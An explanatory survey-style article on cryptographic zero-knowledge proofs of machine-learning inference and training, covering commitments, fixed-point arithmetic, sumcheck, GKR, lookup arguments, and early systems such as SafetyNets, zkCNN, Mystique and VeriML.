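# Cryptographic proofs of machine learning: why proofs of training lagged behind proofs of inference

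## How a model's computation can be proved

A cryptographic proof of machine learning is a string of data that one party, the prover, creates to show that it carried out a machine-learning computation correctly. Another party, the verifier, can check the proof without repeating the computation. A proof of inference shows that a particular model gave a particular output for a particular input. A proof of training shows that a stated learning procedure, run on stated data, produced the model. In many designs the prover keeps the data and the model's weights (the numbers set during training) secret, and researchers call the field zkML, for zero-knowledge machine learning.

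*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces the field back to 2017. Since then, proofs of inference have been produced for much larger models than proofs of training. The largest neural networks for which the survey lists a proof of training, excluding fine-tuning, have about 10 million parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on one of the newest proof systems, describes a proof of inference for a model with 400.7 billion parameters.

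A customer who sends a prompt to a hosted language model gets back only text. As Solberg points out, the customer cannot tell which model wrote it, whether the company compressed the weights more than it advertised, or whether it cut the answer short. The customer wants to know whether a particular model gave this answer, while a regulator is more likely to ask whether the company trained the model the way it claims. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. An insurer wants to know that a hospital's diagnostic model produced a diagnosis before it pays the claim. A government that has several banks jointly train a detector for money laundering wants to know that each bank did its part of the training correctly. Giving the insurer or the government everything it needs to rerun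 the computation would expose the data of patients or bank customers, and whoever reran it would have to pay for the whole computation again.

### The statements

To prove anything about secret weights, the prover first has to pin them down. It does so with a commitment, a short digest that fixes the weights without revealing them. A simple one is a cryptographic hash of the weights together with a random string. Nobody can feasibly find other weights with the same digest, and nobody can read the weights off it. Write Com(W) for the commitment to weights W. The customer's question, the regulator's question and a claim about test accuracy then become:

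| Claim | Public | Committed | Private | What the prover shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of inference | model architecture f, input x, output y | weights W | W | f(W, x) = y |
| Proof of accuracy | f, test set, score m | weights W | W | f(W, ·) scores m on the test set |
| Proof of training | procedure T, with its settings and random seed s | training data D, final weights W | D, W and all weights along the way | T(D, s) = W |

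In each row, the prover also shows that the private values match the public digests. The same Com(W) can appear in all three rows, so a regulator who has checked the training and a customer who has checked an answer can be sure they are referring to the same model.

Small omissions from the statement being proved can let a prover cheat. Solberg's statement for language models includes the rule for when the model stops writing. Without that rule, a server could truncate its replies and still prove them, because every opening stretch of a valid answer would also be valid. His statement also derives the sampling seed partly from a number that the client picks, so the server can't choose the seed freely. Similarly, a prover who could choose the seed for training could train a hundred times and prove only the run it liked best. Finally, a proof ties an answer to a digest, so someone has to tie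 the digest to a model. Solberg has a registry publish the digest when the model is released, because a server that supplied its own could commit to any model it liked.

Cryptographers judge a proof system by four properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that a prover with a false statement succeeds only with negligible probability. The textbook definition in Thaler's *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023) tolerates a soundness error of one third, because repeating the protocol shrinks it, but in practice designers aim for something like 2⁻¹²⁸. Many systems are sound only against provers who cannot break the underlying cryptography. Thaler calls these "arguments", though people working on zkML usually call both kinds "proofs".

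The verifier needs to know that the prover holds weights that match the digest and give the claimed answer. Soundness alone guarantees only that such weights exist. A hash maps a vast number of inputs to each digest, so weights that match the digest and give a false answer may well exist, even if nobody could ever find them. Cryptographers call the private values that make a statement true its witness, and a proof that also guarantees the prover holds the witness is a proof "of knowledge".

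Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A sound system can lack this property. Each Sable proof, for example, opens the encoded weights at random places, 153 per column, and Solberg calculates that a client with about 19,000 proofs could solve for every weight. He therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public. Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to check. A zkSNARK is a proof of knowledge that is both zero-knowledge and succinct and consists of a single message from prover to verifier. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) that people in the blockchain world often call a proof "ZK" when it is merely succinct.

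### From a model to a circuit

Most of these proof systems work on arithmetic circuits, which are computations written as additions and multiplications in a finite field. The usual field is the set of integers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, with every result replaced by its remainder when divided by p. Division in the field reverses this multiplication. In Thaler's example with p = 5, dividing 4 by 3 gives 3, because 3 × 3 = 9, which leaves remainder 4.

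A neuron that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b fits this format directly, with two multiplications and two additions. The prover runs the model, records every intermediate value and proves that the values satisfy all the equations. Compilers build the circuit for a whole network by joining ready-made blocks of equations, one for each operation. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied such circuits with up to 25.3 million equations.

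Weights are fractions, though, and a field holds only integers. The standard solution is to multiply each real number by a fixed scale and round the result, which gives a fixed-point number. At scale 256, 1.5 becomes 384 and 0.25 becomes 64. Their product, 24,576, includes the scale twice, so the prover has to divide it by 256, a step called truncation. The result is 96, which represents 96/256, or 0.375, the correct product of 1.5 and 0.25.

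Dividing by 256 inside the field works for 24,576 because 256 divides it exactly, but it fails for most numbers. If 0.3 replaces 0.25, it scales to 76.8 and rounds to 77, and the product is 384 × 77 = 29,568, or 115.5 times 256. Field division then returns 115 + (p + 1)/2, which is far too large to approximate 115.5. The prover therefore does the division outside the circuit and supplies the quotient q = 115 and the remainder r = 128, and the circuit checks that 29,568 = 256q + r.

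That equation alone doesn't force the prover to supply the correct q and r. For 24,576, a cheating prover could supply q = 1,000 and r = −231,424, which satisfy the equation but turn 0.375 into about 3.9. The circuit must also check that r lies between 0 and 255, and that q is small enough for 256q + r to stay below p. Only one pair satisfies the equation and both bounds. Xue and colleagues warn that if a circuit lacks such a check, a prover can claim an output that the model never computed, and the proof will not reveal the forgery. Compilers err on the side of caution and add checks everywhere. Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes only the checks already implied by the rest of the circuit, which cut the number of equations by 25.5% on average and by 48.7% at best. Truncations and their checks are a large part of the prover's work, because a network needs a truncation for roughly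 every sum of products, and a training run needs all of them again at every update.

Comparison is awkward because a finite field has no order. By convention, the upper half of the field stands for negative numbers. *Bionetta* (2025), a proof system for small devices, gives the example of multiplying 0.2 by −0.3 at scale 32 with p = 9,967. The factors become 6 and −10, and their product, −60, is stored as 9,907. To test whether x < y, the prover can show that x − y falls in the negative half, but the subtraction can wrap around. With p = 17, the number −5 is stored as 12, and 7 − (−5) is also 12, so the test would wrongly show that 7 is less than −5. *ZKBoost* (2026), a system for proving the training of boosted decision trees, prevents this by keeping all values within a quarter of p on either side of zero. It finds the sign by splitting the difference into groups of bits. For a 32-bit number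 in 8-bit groups, one comparison requires seven extra committed values, four table lookups and three multiplications. The ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and is among the most common steps in a neural network, needs a comparison for every value it handles.

Ordinary sums can also wrap around. Small primes make provers fast because each field element fits in a machine word, but they leave less room for large sums. Solberg uses a prime of about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹. Every equation in his system therefore comes with bounds that keep both sides below p. Other designers use primes of around 250 bits, which easily fit any intermediate value but make arithmetic slower.

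A proof also needs an exact definition of the correct output, because floating-point results on a graphics processor change with the order of additions and the number of requests in a batch. Solberg replaces the model with an exact integer function, which the server must run for its answers to match the proof. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses an error budget instead, accepting any value within a tolerance that covers the rounding. This is easier to reconcile with ordinary training code, but it gives a dishonest prover some freedom within the tolerance, and the designers must show that this freedom is harmless.

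### Why checking can cost less than computing

None of this would help if the verifier had to redo the arithmetic. The reason it does not is easiest to see with a matrix product, the operation that dominates neural networks. Suppose a prover claims that A × B = C, where

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

The verifier picks a random number, say 10, and forms the vector r = (1, 10). It computes Br = (65, 87) and then A(Br) = (239, 543). It also computes Cr = (239, 543). The results agree, so the verifier accepts without multiplying A by B.

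A prover who knows the random number in advance can choose a wrong C that passes the check. With 29 and 21 in the top row instead of 19 and 22, Cr is still (239, 543). If the verifier had drawn 11, the true top entry would have been 261 and the false one 260. The prover must therefore fix C before the verifier draws the number. Freivalds published this check in 1977. Thaler's presentation of it uses the vector (1, t, t², …) for n × n matrices, so each row of C acts as the coefficients of a polynomial in t. Two different polynomials of degree n − 1 agree on at most n − 1 points, so a false C passes with probability at most (n − 1)/p. For n = 4,096, the school method of multiplying the matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million. With a 31-bit prime, the probability of error would be roughly one in 500,000, which is far too high for cryptography,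 so Solberg draws the random numbers from a field with about 2¹²⁴ elements.

The verifier in this check still reads all three matrices. In a proof of inference, one of them holds secret weights, and the others hold intermediate values that would take a long time to send. Sumcheck, an interactive protocol, gets around this by reducing a claim about a huge sum to a check at one random point. The prover claims that a polynomial f in m variables, summed over all 2ᵐ settings of the variables to 0 or 1, equals β. In the first round, the prover sends a polynomial g₁ in one variable, which should be the sum of f over all the other variables. The verifier checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = β, draws a random t₁ and asks the prover to show that g₁(t₁) equals the sum of f with its first variable fixed at t₁. This new sum has one variable fewer. After m rounds no sum is left, and the verifier evaluates f once,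 at the random point (t₁, …, tₘ).

MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, illustrates the protocol with f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ modulo 7. When each variable is 0 or 1, the four values of f are 0, 1, 1 and 2, which sum to 4. Suppose a prover claims the sum is 5. The honest polynomial, 1 + 2X, would fail the verifier's check because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so the prover sends 1 + 3X, whose values add up to 5. The verifier randomly draws 5 and gets 1 + 15 = 16, or 2 modulo 7. The prover now needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, and sends 4 + X. The verifier draws 3, gets 0, and rejects the claim because f(5, 3) = 8, or 1. A false polynomial in one round forces the prover to send another in the next, unless the verifier draws a point where the false and true polynomials agree. The notes bound the prover's chance of success by md divided by the size of the field,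 where m is the number of variables and d is the highest power of any one variable.

To apply sumcheck to a matrix, the prover and verifier number its entries in binary. Exactly one polynomial with degree at most 1 in each variable equals the corresponding entry at every bit string. This polynomial, called the multilinear extension, also has values at points that are not made of bits. Each entry of the product C = AB is a sum of products of entries of A and B, so sumcheck over the inner dimension can check a claim about the value of C's extension at a random point. This takes 12 rounds for an inner dimension of 4,096. The prover's extra work grows with the number of entries in A and B, so for large matrices it is far less than the work of the multiplication itself.

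At the end, the verifier needs one value of the extension of A and one of the extension of B. If B holds secret weights, the prover supplies the value for B through a polynomial commitment, which lets it commit to a polynomial and later prove the polynomial's value at a single point. Hiding that value too requires additional random masking.

The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, suits a neural network's many layers because it applies sumcheck to one layer after another. MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) introduces it through a naive version, in which the verifier asks for the two values that feed the output, picks one at random, asks for the two values that feed that one, and continues down to the input. If the output is false, some value below it must be false too, but the verifier catches the error only by guessing the false branch at every layer, which at depth 20 happens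 about once in a million tries. GKR replaces single values with claims about the multilinear extension of an entire layer, so that one wrong value anywhere changes the extension almost everywhere. Sumcheck reduces a claim about one layer to claims about the layer below, until the remaining claims are about the input, which the verifier knows, and the committed weights. The prover never has to commit to the values in between. The length of the proof grows with the number of layers times the logarithm of their width, and MIT's notes put it at a few kilobytes for a circuit of about a million gates and depth 20.

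The steps above need a verifier who sends random numbers. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes the need for this exchange by having the prover compute each random number as a hash of everything it has sent so far. Anyone can recompute the hashes afterwards.

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications well and functions such as ReLU or the exponential badly. For these, designers use a lookup argument, a proof that certain values all appear in a precomputed table. The table for ReLU lists pairs of inputs and outputs, such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5), and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the list. The range check on a truncation remainder is also a lookup, in the table 0 to 255. In the variant called LogUp, a prover who looked up 3, 3 and 5 declares that 3 occurs twice and 5 once, and shows at a random point Z that

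1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5).

A false 9 that is not in the table would add a term 1/(Z − 9) on the left with nothing on the right to match it. But in a field where p equals 0, p copies of the same false value add up to p/(Z − 9) = 0, and the mismatch disappears. One pass of 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups in Sable, hundreds of times more than p, so Solberg splits them into batches smaller than p.

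The remaining tool is recursion. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a prover can write the verifier as a circuit and prove that the verifier accepted an earlier proof. This can be used to compress a long proof. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 134.8 mebibytes, and Solberg plans to replace it with a short proof that the long one is valid. The circuit for this is large because it has to contain everything the verifier does, including 4.2 million calls to a hash function, which Solberg reduced from 17.8 million. He has so far built only parts of it. Recursion can also chain proofs together. The proof for step 100 of a computation can include the check of the proof for step 99, so the verifier has to check only the last proof. Peng and colleagues describe a system called Kaizen that joins the proofs of many training steps in this way. It is the natural design for training, which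 repeats the same step thousands of times or more.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Allen and colleagues express the guarantee as an equation, Output = Program(Input). Their example is a program that fetches a weather report. Cryptography can establish that the report came from a particular website and that the program processed it correctly, but not that the report is accurate. Similarly, a proof of training does not show that the training data are trustworthy. Xing and colleagues worry about participants who plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data. If the committed data include the poisoned examples, the proof is still valid, because the committed procedure did produce the weights from those data. A proof of accuracy likewise covers only the stated test set, and it remains valid even if the developer trained on the test questions.

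Safety is harder to prove, because a prover can only prove what someone has written as equations, and nobody has defined a safe model in terms of its weights. A company could train a model to write malware and still give a regulator a valid proof of every training step.

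## The first proofs of inference, 2017 to 2022

*SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) was the first paper to use sumcheck and GKR on a neural network, years after both protocols were introduced. It keeps nothing secret and assumes a client who already knows the network's weights and only wants to avoid the work of running it. The client sends a batch of images or sound clips to a server, which returns the outputs and then answers the client's random challenges about them.

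SafetyNets applies GKR to the network's layers, using two sumchecks for each. The first reduces a claim about the output of the matrix product to a claim about the weights, which the client can check itself, and a claim about the layer's inputs. The second reduces the claim about the inputs to one about the output of the previous matrix product, before the activation function was applied.

A claim can be carried through an activation function in this way only if the function is a polynomial. ReLU is not one, so Ghodsi and colleagues replaced it with squaring. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of an image, with a sum over the region. They could keep the usual softmax at the end because the server sends its inputs to the client, which computes the softmax itself. The changes did little harm to accuracy on the tasks they tried, and their network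 recognised 99.4% of handwritten digits in the MNIST test set.

They measured performance on a laptop processor, an Intel Core i7-4600U, using a four-layer speech network with about 12 million weights. Making the proof added 5% to the time the server needed to run the network in field arithmetic. For batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, checking the proof was 8 to 82 times faster than running the network, and the client and server exchanged less than 8 kilobytes. Much of this efficiency comes from the large batches. For 2,048 inputs, one layer of 2,000 neurons takes about 8 billion multiplications, while the prover's extra work grows with 2,000 × (2,000 + 2,048), or about 8 million. The client has to read each weight only once per batch. Later systems in this period had harder tasks, and none came close to a 5% overhead.

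Squaring also limits the depth of the network, because it doubles the number of digits at every layer and SafetyNets has no truncation to shorten them. In a digit-recognition network with only two convolutional layers, Ghodsi and colleagues saw values of 1.3 × 10¹⁵ when they scaled inputs and weights by 16. Scaling by 64 produced values of 5.6 × 10²¹, too large for their 61-bit prime. With 16 layers, the numbers would have had tens of thousands of times as many digits as at the start. Deeper networks needed truncation and ReLU, and proofs for customers who are not allowed to see the weights needed zero knowledge.

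### Hidden models and cheaper convolutions

Wang and Hoang (2022), who introduced *ezDPS*, a proof system for a pipeline ending in a support-vector machine, date zero-knowledge machine learning from a 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues. That paper introduced zkDT, a protocol for decision trees. According to Peng and colleagues, zkDT lets the owner of a tree prove a prediction, or the tree's accuracy on a public dataset, without revealing the tree. A decision tree classifies a case by following one path of comparisons from the root to a leaf, so a proof of one prediction can ignore the rest of the tree. A neural network has no such shortcut because every input passes through every layer.

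Most of the multiplications in image networks were in convolutions. A convolution slides a small set of weights, the kernel, across the input and computes a sum of products at each position. With l weights and n inputs, an ordinary circuit needs about l × n multiplications. In 2020 Lee, Ko, Kim and Oh published vCNN, which treats the whole convolution as one product of two polynomials. Take the kernel (5, 6) and the input (1, 2, 3, 4):

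(5 + 6Z)(1 + 2Z + 3Z² + 4Z³) = 5 + 16Z + 27Z² + 38Z³ + 24Z⁴.

The three middle coefficients are the sums at the kernel's three positions, with the kernel reversed. For example, 27 is 6 × 2 + 5 × 3. The network does not use the first and last coefficients, where the kernel extends past the edge of the input.

An ordinary circuit would multiply all eight pairs of numbers. In vCNN, the prover supplies the coefficients, and the proof system checks the equation at a single value of Z that the prover could not predict. At Z = 10, the left side is 65 × 4,321 = 280,865, which equals the right side. The work grows with l + n instead of l × n. For a 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 image, l + n is 1,033 and l × n is 9,216. ReLU and pooling are not polynomial products, so vCNN proves them with an ordinary circuit and uses commitments to show that both parts use the same values.

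Peng and colleagues report that vCNN sped up proving by 20 times on a small MNIST network and 18,000 times on VGG16, a 16-layer image network, where they put its proving time at about 8 hours. The older method would then have needed about 16 years on VGG16, so the larger speed-up has to be an extrapolation. *zkVC* (2025) says that vCNN's trick depends on the structure of convolutions and does not carry over directly to general matrix products. This limit mattered later for language models, which consist mostly of such products.

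*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) used sumcheck again to prove convolutions. The fast way to multiply two long polynomials, and so to compute a convolution, is the fast Fourier transform (FFT). It evaluates both polynomials at N special points, where their values can be multiplied pair by pair, and the result is then transformed back. The FFT takes about N log N steps. *zkCNN* treats the transform as multiplication by an N × N matrix. Sumcheck can verify that product, and the matrix is so regular that the prover never has to write out its N² entries. The extra work of proving the transform grows only in proportion to N, so for large inputs it is less than the work of computing the transform. As in SafetyNets, the prover does not have to commit to most of the values between layers. For ReLU and max pooling, it supplies the bits of the numbers as additional private inputs.

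zkCNN proved an inference of VGG16 in 88.3 seconds while hiding the weights, and the 341-kilobyte proof took 59.3 milliseconds to check. This version of VGG16, used for 32 × 32 images, had 15 million parameters, while the version for full-size photographs has 138 million. Balbás, Fiore and colleagues class both vCNN and zkCNN as dedicated proof systems, which give up generality for speed. Dedicated systems for convolutional networks kept improving, and *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) proved VGG16 in 12.6 seconds.

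### Signs, rounding and ReLU

Even after convolutions could be proved efficiently, operations that need a number's sign or its individual bits still took a lot of work. ZEN, a compiler that Feng, Qin and colleagues published in 2021, reduced this work by changing how the network rounds. Many compressed networks store a weight as an 8-bit integer q that stands for (q − z) × s, where the offset z and the scale s are the same for a whole layer. The difference q − z can be negative, which can make products negative too. With z = 128, for instance, (130 − 128)(100 − 128) = −56. Finding a sign in a finite field takes a lot of computation, so ZEN multiplies out the brackets and moves the subtracted terms to the other side of the equation. The circuit then works only with positive numbers.

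ZEN also packs several small integers into one large field element, so that one multiplication can replace several. In ordinary decimals, for example, 5,003 × 7 = 35,021, which contains both 5 × 7 = 35 and 3 × 7 = 21. But ZEN used an older general-purpose proof system, and according to the summary published with *zkCNN* (2021), zkCNN was 213 times faster than ZEN on LeNet-5, a small network with five layers.

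*Mystique* (Weng, Yang and colleagues, 2021) lets the prover switch between arithmetic in a large field, which is efficient for matrix products, and arithmetic on individual bits, which is efficient for comparisons. The proof is interactive, and the verifier must hold secret keys. For each private value x, the prover holds a tag M and the verifier holds keys K and Δ, with M = K + Δx. If Δ = 7, K = 20 and x = 5, the tag is 55. To claim that x is 6, the prover would need the tag 62, which it cannot work out without knowing Δ. Making these tags takes very little computation, but the prover has to send data for every multiplication, and the proof convinces only the verifier who holds the keys.

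To convert a field element x into bits, the two sides use a random number r that the prover has already committed to both as a field element and as bits. The prover sends x − r, which reveals nothing about x because r is random, and a circuit on bits adds r back. Suppose p = 13, x = 9 and r = 11. The prover sends −2, which is 11 modulo 13. The circuit adds 11 to the bits of r, gets 22, and subtracts 13 to get the bits of 9. A dishonest prover might commit to an r whose two forms disagree. To catch this, the parties make more of these random numbers than they need, open a few at random and test the others against each other, as Weng (2024) explains in *A New Paradigm for Efficient and Scalable Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the thesis that includes Mystique. For a million conversions, making about three times as many as needed keeps the chance of successful cheating below 2⁻⁴⁰. *Appenzeller to Brie*,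 a parallel project, developed similar conversions and added checks for truncation and comparison.

With these conversions Mystique could prove ResNet-101, a network with 101 layers and 42.5 million parameters, on 32 × 32 images. In Weng's results, the proof took 262 seconds with a public model and a private image, and 535 seconds with private weights. The survey by Peng and colleagues lists the first figure as Mystique's time. Tying the private weights to a public commitment, which shows which model produced the answer, took another 1,169 seconds, more than two thirds of the total of about 28 minutes. A prover can spread that extra time over many answers from the same model.

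Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values in a layer, took about 70% of the time spent on the inference itself, because Mystique converted numbers to floating point and back to keep the step accurate. In *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) attributed most of the inefficiency in proofs of non-linear functions to conversions between field elements and bits, and reported speed-ups of 50 to 179 times over the best earlier work.

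### MobileNet v2 and full-size photographs

All of these networks worked on tiny images. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) presented the first zkSNARK for a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 categories. The paper used MobileNet v2, which Google had designed for phones, and Halo2, an existing general-purpose proof system from the cryptocurrency Zcash.

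Halo2 arranges the computation in a grid and lets the designer write equations for whole rows. Kang and colleagues wrote an equation that checks a sum of products in a single row. After each sum, the network has to rescale the result, replace negative numbers with zero and cap the rest at 255. Their circuit rescales by division, then does the other two steps with one lookup in a table of pairs such as (−12, 0), (37, 37) and (300, 255). Each layer has its own scale, so a straightforward design would need a separate table for each layer. They approximated all the scales by fractions with the same denominator so that the layers could share a table, which slightly reduced accuracy.

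The most accurate version had the correct category among its top five guesses for 79.2% of photographs. Its proof took 41 minutes to make.

| System | Network | Weights | Proving time | Checking time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | 4-layer speech network, about 12 million weights | public | 5% more than running the network | 8 to 82 times faster than running the network | under 8 KB per batch |
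| Mystique | ResNet-101, 42.5 million parameters | public | 262 s | verifier takes part throughout | 0.99 GB |
| Mystique | ResNet-101, 42.5 million parameters | private | 535 s | verifier takes part throughout | 1.98 GB |
| zkCNN | VGG16, 15 million parameters | private | 88.3 s | 59.3 ms | 341 KB |
| Halo2 | MobileNet v2, smallest version | private | 163.2 s | 0.74 s | 6.5 KB |
| Halo2 | MobileNet v2, most accurate version | private | 2,457.5 s | 10.27 s | 6.0 KB |

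The times come from very different machines. Ghodsi and colleagues used a laptop processor. Weng ran Mystique on two cloud machines with eight virtual processors each and a 200-megabit-per-second connection. Kang and colleagues rented a server with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory. The table's times for Kang and colleagues leave out the commitment to the weights. Without that commitment, a proof shows only that the prover knows some weights that give this output, which tells a customer almost nothing. Kang and colleagues found that committing to the weights took about as long as proving the inference, so a realistic total is roughly double the time listed.

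Comparisons in the papers need similar care. Kang and colleagues could not reproduce any of the earlier systems, so they used published times, or scaled them, and concluded that a network comparable to their smallest MobileNet would take at least 1,597 seconds with zkCNN, 20,000 with ZEN and 172,800 (48 hours) with vCNN. Liu and colleagues estimated that zkCNN was 1,264 times faster than vCNN on VGG16, which implies 31 hours for vCNN, and the survey gives 8 hours. None of these three vCNN figures deserves much weight.

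The estimate for zkCNN depends on whether one counts multiplications or intermediate values. VGG16 for small images needs about 313 million multiplications, roughly twice as many as the most accurate MobileNet in the table, yet zkCNN proved it in a small fraction of the time. But MobileNets produce many more intermediate values for each multiplication, and each value needs rounding. The MobileNet proof probably did not advance raw proving speed much for convolutional networks, but it was about 6 kilobytes, covered a network that people used on real photographs, and was made with off-the-shelf software. *ZKTorch* (2025) finds that general circuits like these were too inefficient for large models and that custom protocols were hard to adapt to new architectures. Both problems came up again with language models.

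### Proofs of accuracy

Several of these systems could also prove a model's accuracy, which matters more to a customer choosing a model than any one answer. The simplest way is to prove the model's output on every test example, which multiplies the work. Liu and colleagues did this for VGG16 on 20 images. Weng measured 7.3 hours to prove the accuracy of a public ResNet-101 on 100 private images. *pvCNN* (2022) also allowed private test data by running the first part of the network on encrypted inputs.

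Twenty images are too few to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. Kang and colleagues calculated that a customer would need 600 test images to be 95% confident that the true accuracy was no more than 5 percentage points below the measured one. The proofs would cost about $100 with their smallest MobileNet. For a margin of 1 point, the customer would need 14,979 images, and the proofs would cost about $2,500.

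The protocol also stops the provider from training on the test set, because the provider must commit to its weights before the customer sends it. The customer has to publish a hash of the test set beforehand, so it can't swap in harder examples after seeing the provider's commitment. Both sides put down deposits to discourage them from quitting partway through.

### Why inference was a convenient target

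Inference suited these methods partly because the weights stay the same from one answer to the next. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Secure and Private Machine Learning* (Fiore, 2024) points out that one commitment to the weights serves every client. The circuit also stays the same, because an image network performs the same operations in the same order for every photograph, so a compiler can lay out the whole circuit in advance. For the most accurate MobileNet, Kang and colleagues needed 22 minutes of setup, but only once for the architecture, and could reuse it with any weights.

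Each proof also covers only one pass through the network. The developer can train in floating point and round the weights afterwards, as Ghodsi and colleagues did. Rounding errors can build up from layer to layer, but they don't carry over to the next image, which starts from the same weights. Weng measured the effect of rounding on 10,000 images. Accuracy differed by 0.02% between ordinary ResNet-101 and the version inside the proof, and for 95% of the images, the distance between the two versions' lists of ten predicted probabilities was less than 0.006.

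Because a false prediction does not affect the others, a customer does not need a proof of each one. In a scheme by Kang and colleagues, the provider commits to a large batch of predictions, and the customer picks some at random for the provider to prove. If 366 of them check out, the customer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the batch are false. Kang and colleagues put the cost at $61, which would add 4% to the $1,500 that Google charged for classifying a million images, if Google's model were as cheap to prove as the smallest MobileNet.

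In 2017, Ghodsi and colleagues expected that SafetyNets could be extended to training. The first proofs of training began to appear two years later, mostly for much simpler models.

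## The first proofs of training: linear, logistic and support-vector models, 2019 to 2022

Researchers attempted proofs of training almost as early as proofs of inference. *VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) described a system that could prove parts of a training run for six kinds of model. It first appeared in September 2019, and of the inference systems described above, only SafetyNets is older. Peng and colleagues list VeriML under 2021, the year of its journal version.

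The models stayed small, though, and much of the early work dealt with three simple ones. Linear regression predicts a number, such as the price of a house, by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A support-vector machine (SVM) sorts cases into two classes by the sign of a weighted sum, and training adjusts the weights to make the gap between the classes as wide as possible. The versions that Zhao and colleagues tested had about 13 to 15 weights each, whereas ResNet-101, for which Mystique proved an inference two years later, has 42.5 million.

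### Checking only the fit

For linear regression, a prover can avoid proving the training run because a formula gives the best weights directly. Training minimises the average squared difference between the predictions and the true values. If X is the table of training examples, with one row per example, and y is the list of true values, then the best weights w satisfy XᵀXw = Xᵀy, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. With a single feature, this becomes (Σx²)w = Σxy. For two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 1, both sums are 5, so w = 1. A prover can commit to the data and the weights and show that the equation holds, regardless of how it found the weights.

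*Ligero++* (Bhadauria, Fang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof system and tested it on linear regression, among other tasks, according to *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023). The later paper, which presents a proof covering every step of a logistic regression, reports that Ligero++ ran out of memory at about 2,000 training examples on a machine with 64 gigabytes. Most systems of this kind have to hold every intermediate value of the computation in memory while they make the proof. Garg and colleagues also call Ligero++ the only earlier work they know of that mentions using a succinct proof system for training, but they overlook VeriML.

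They object to the statement being proved as well as to the memory the proof took. The equation shows that the weights fit the data, but a regulator may need to know that the developer followed a particular procedure. Differentially private training, for example, adds random noise to protect the people in the dataset, and checking the fit can't show that the noise was added properly. Training also often stops before it reaches the best possible fit, so honestly trained weights could fail the check. These objections matter little if the agreed procedure is to find the best-fitting weights, because then the equation covers everything the verifier wants to know. But logistic regression and SVMs have no such formula, so a program has to find their weights step by step.

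### Paying for a training run

The usual way to train a model is stochastic gradient descent. The program takes a small batch of examples, compares the model's predictions with the true answers, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each update is called an iteration, and a pass through the whole dataset is called an epoch.

Zhao and colleagues had in mind a client who supplies the data and pays a cloud server to do this work. Nobody knows beforehand how many iterations the model will need, so a server could run 1,000, bill for 10,000 and return a model with the right number of weights. The client wants evidence that the server did the work, and the server doesn't want to reveal the model until the client has paid. The client is therefore the verifier and the server is the prover. Unlike the regulator in the first section, this verifier already has the training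 data, and only the weights are private.

The obvious design is a single circuit for the entire run. A circuit can't loop, so it needs a separate copy of the update for each iteration. Tan, Gascón and colleagues point out that the prover's work therefore grows in proportion to the number of iterations. Zhao and colleagues needed 0.51 seconds to prove one update of a linear model with 13 weights, on a batch of 128 examples. At that rate, 100,000 updates would take about 14 hours. Their small neural network needed 16.7 seconds per update, so the same number of updates would take 19 days. Much of this time went on hashing between updates, so a single circuit could save some of it, but the prover would have to fit the whole run into memory.

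VeriML instead has the server prove a random sample of iterations. The server must commit to the whole run before the client chooses the sample, because otherwise it could run only those iterations and invent the rest. The client also needs to know that the update being proved is the one it asked for. Otherwise, a server asked for iteration 10,000 could apply one correct update to any weights it liked and prove that.

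### One update at scale 100

A model with one weight, trained on one example per batch, illustrates what the server has to prove. The weight is 0.5, the input is 2, the true value is 3, and the learning rate, which sets the step size, is 0.1. In fixed-point form at scale 100, these become w = 50, x = 200, y = 300 and a learning rate of 10.

- The prediction is 50 × 200 = 10,000, which the prover truncates to 100.
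- The error is 100 − 300 = −200.
- The gradient is −200 × 200 = −40,000, which the prover truncates to −400.
- The step is 10 × −400 = −4,000, which the prover truncates to −40.
- The new weight is 50 − (−40) = 90, or 0.9.

The update moved the prediction from 1 to 1.8, closer to the true value of 3. It needed three truncations for a single weight, and in an ordinary circuit each truncation requires the range checks described in the first section.

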